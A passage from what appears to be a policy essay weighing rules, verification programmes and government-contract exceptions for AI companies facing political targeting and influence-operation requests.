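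A rule should probably distinguish between kinds of data rather than kinds of people. It could allow a profile to include a legislator's votes, speeches and declared donors, which are public business, but not her health or her children's school. This would keep out the worst material, but a client could still learn a lot about how to persuade her, since past votes are good evidence of what she might support next.

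Among the possible rules, only one requiring disclosure of the sponsor separates the health department from the public relations firm. It doesn't address true messages sent selectively, or a party that openly inflames a religious dispute. It is also hard to apply at the analysis stage, because there is usually no message to sign yet. A company could ask users to confirm that the eventual message will name its sponsor. An operator would readily confirm this, but the company would then have clear grounds for a ban if the message appeared under a false name.

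Finally, a drafter could permit advice and restrict systems connected to distribution. OpenAI already bars users from connecting campaign messages to third-party distribution tools. Anthropic restricts tools and infrastructure only for deceptive campaigns. A company can often see such a connection, because the model may need access to the mailing service or social media account. The restriction would affect software like the Malaysian platform, and the operator whose personas used Claude to decide which posts to like. It would not cover a user who sends forty emails by hand, or one who downloads a spreadsheet of names and uploads it to a mailing service, which takes about a minute.

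These lines work better together. A company might forbid connected systems that match named private people to political messages. That would stop a campaign from automatically matching messages to everyone in its voter file, but a council candidate could still ask for advice about visiting forty homes. The rule wouldn't cover the cases involving the commentators, the religious grievances or the legislators, so the company would still need a rule against deception, and perhaps one on sensitive data.

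### Responses short of refusal

**Asking about purpose** requires a sentence or two from an honest user. An operator can lie, as the Malaysian operator did by presenting the platform as a defensive tool, but the company can then compare that answer with the account's later behaviour. The question is useful only if some answers would change what the model does. And a dissident who wants to know which foreign journalists might listen to her may not want to explain why.

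**Giving only aggregate results** would suit the health department well. A model could report that barbers and football coaches reach young men in one district better than clergy do, and the department's staff probably know the barbers already. The nonprofit would get almost nothing useful, because it needs to know which accounts are suspicious. The consultancy would get nearly everything it wanted, because aggregate results protect the people in the data but can still help someone divide an electorate.

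**Limiting volume** mainly affects large campaigns. Suppose a company lets each account match 500 voters to messages per week. A candidate trying to reach 2,000 households would need a month, while an operator with 29 accounts, like the one in Bangladesh, could process 14,500 voters in the first week. Anthropic forbids using several accounts to get around its safeguards, so it could close all 29, but only if it noticed that they belonged together. No sensible limit would hinder a user studying twelve legislators or thirty commentators, and good analysis probably matters most for such narrow operations.

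**Reviewing the account** is the only one of these responses that could connect a harmless-looking ranking to fake personas elsewhere. It intrudes on users' privacy and can raise false alarms, but it needn't end in a ban. Anthropic also tells users that a blocked answer "does not by itself indicate a violation", which could keep a charity worker from taking a refusal as an accusation and giving up.

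### Verified access in cybersecurity and biology

A company can check who a user is and then relax some safeguards, instead of guessing at the purpose of every request. Anthropic does this for security professionals, whose work also looks much like an attack. *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers Anthropic introduced in October 2026.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
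|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For the middle tier, a testing firm needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can show at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data and can withdraw access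 at any time.

The part on client work is the most relevant to influence operations. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to do security work for customers must apply again for each service, explain what the customers will receive, and name a company officer who signs off. In politics, too, the analyst often works for someone else, and the sponsor's identity may matter more than the analyst's. A political version could require a consultancy to name each client to the AI company, even if the public never saw the list.

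The comparison with security testing fails because nobody has the authority to approve the targeting of an electorate. Individual voters could consent, but that is hard to verify. An in-house testing team, by contrast, must confirm that somebody with authority over the system has approved each test in advance, and a bank can give that approval for an attack on its own network.

Verification also adjusts Anthropic's safeguards, but the usage policy still applies in full. Anthropic's current policy doesn't ban voter targeting by a campaign that operates openly, so verification would mostly protect the campaign from mistaken blocks and suspicion. Verification would be far more valuable under OpenAI's policy, but it would have to create an exception to that policy's written ban on voter targeting.

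The biology programmes rely more on institutions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that the company developed with the American government, which also helped enrol the first participants. The programme gives access to the model Claude Mythos 5.1, which was initially limited to organisations in the United States. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. In politics, the purpose requirement would rule out very little, because almost anything that might win votes fits a political party's mission.

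Biosecurity researchers have published similar proposals. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers the general approach. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows from banks' checks against money laundering. It argues that a company needs both identity checks and monitoring, because a verified user may gradually turn to misuse, and monitoring can't show who is responsible if the user is anonymous. Both points apply to political work. A registered party can run fake accounts, so its registration shouldn't exempt it from review.

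*Know Your Scientist* relies on universities and laboratories that already vet their staff through hiring, training and ethics review. Political campaigns have no real equivalent. A party hires people for loyalty and energy, often for a few months, and no ethics board reviews its leaflets.

### Who could verify a political client

Google already verifies election advertisers in the United States, so a company can do this on a large scale. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Adds Commercial Exemptions To US Election Advertising Policy*, reports that Google now exempts ads that feature a candidate solely for a government programme or commercial product, provided they make no political references. The exemption is reasonable, since a flu vaccination ad isn't really an election ad, but it shows that a rule can treat every candidate identically and still favour whoever is in office. A governor running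 for re-election can appear in a flu vaccination ad without verification, while her challenger has no government programme to advertise.

Copying the cybersecurity requirements would make this worse. A new party that registered three months before the election might have no previous clients, accreditation or published work. A two-week review that began in late October could take up the rest of the campaign.

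An AI company could avoid some of this by relying on election authorities. It might verify anyone who appears on a ballot or files a spending report, without judging whether they are respectable. This would treat a first-time candidate and a president alike, at least in countries with fair registration. It wouldn't help the railway ramp group, which has no candidate. In a country where the government decides which parties may exist, this rule would give the government's supporters access and exclude the opposition. Exiled parties couldn't register.

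The company could do the checking itself, but it would then be deciding which political groups deserve better tools. It would also hold their members' identity documents, which a hostile government might try to steal or demand. An independent body with members from several parties would be more credible in an established democracy. But it would probably still underrepresent parties that don't exist yet, and it is hard to see how it could work across 100 countries.

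As safeguards, whoever did the verifying could ask every applicant for the same few documents, publish how many applications they rejected and why, and set a short deadline after which a candidate on the ballot gets provisional access. An outside panel could hear appeals. The company could also require verification only for work on individual voters, so that a rejected group could still use ordinary analysis.

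These arrangements would establish who a client is, which is useful when something goes wrong, but not whether the client is honest. The public relations firm in the fourth request could be a registered business with real staff and a good reputation and still be dishonest.

### Exceptions for government customers

Governments complicate all of these rules because they run both health campaigns and influence operations, and AI companies sell to them under separate terms. Anthropic's contracts can adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities". A health ministry would rarely need such a contract to find community leaders, but a military unit might need one if it wanted to divide a foreign electorate by religious grievance.

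Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the American defence department and other national security agencies used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. According to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*, the company refused to allow two uses in its contracts with the department: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Covert persuasion of foreign publics was not one of them, but the ordinary ban on deceptive campaigns may still apply to it.

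OpenAI must review and approve any use of its models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. It considers the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and each approval covers only that partner and use. It also prohibits mass domestic surveillance and helping agencies evade legal oversight. A request to profile foreign legislators for an intelligence agency would get a separate decision, which is better than a blanket exemption. But the public may never learn what OpenAI decided. Some of these profiles would also be ordinary diplomacy, since an ambassador should know how legislators have voted before meeting them.

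A company could reduce the uncertainty by stating which bans no government contract can remove. Anthropic has done something similar in cybersecurity, where it prohibits election interference in every tier of its verification programme, including the top one, for which it reviews applicants together with the American government. Anthropic could add covert persuasion, or at least covert persuasion of a country's own citizens, to the list of uses it refuses in every contract.

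The broader version would be harder to defend to a government at war. An army may want to impersonate enemy officers on the radio to persuade their soldiers to surrender, which could save lives on both sides. If a company allowed that but banned impersonating citizens in another country's election, it would need to distinguish wartime deception of soldiers from peacetime deception of voters. It could publish that distinction in its policy without revealing anything about a particular operation.
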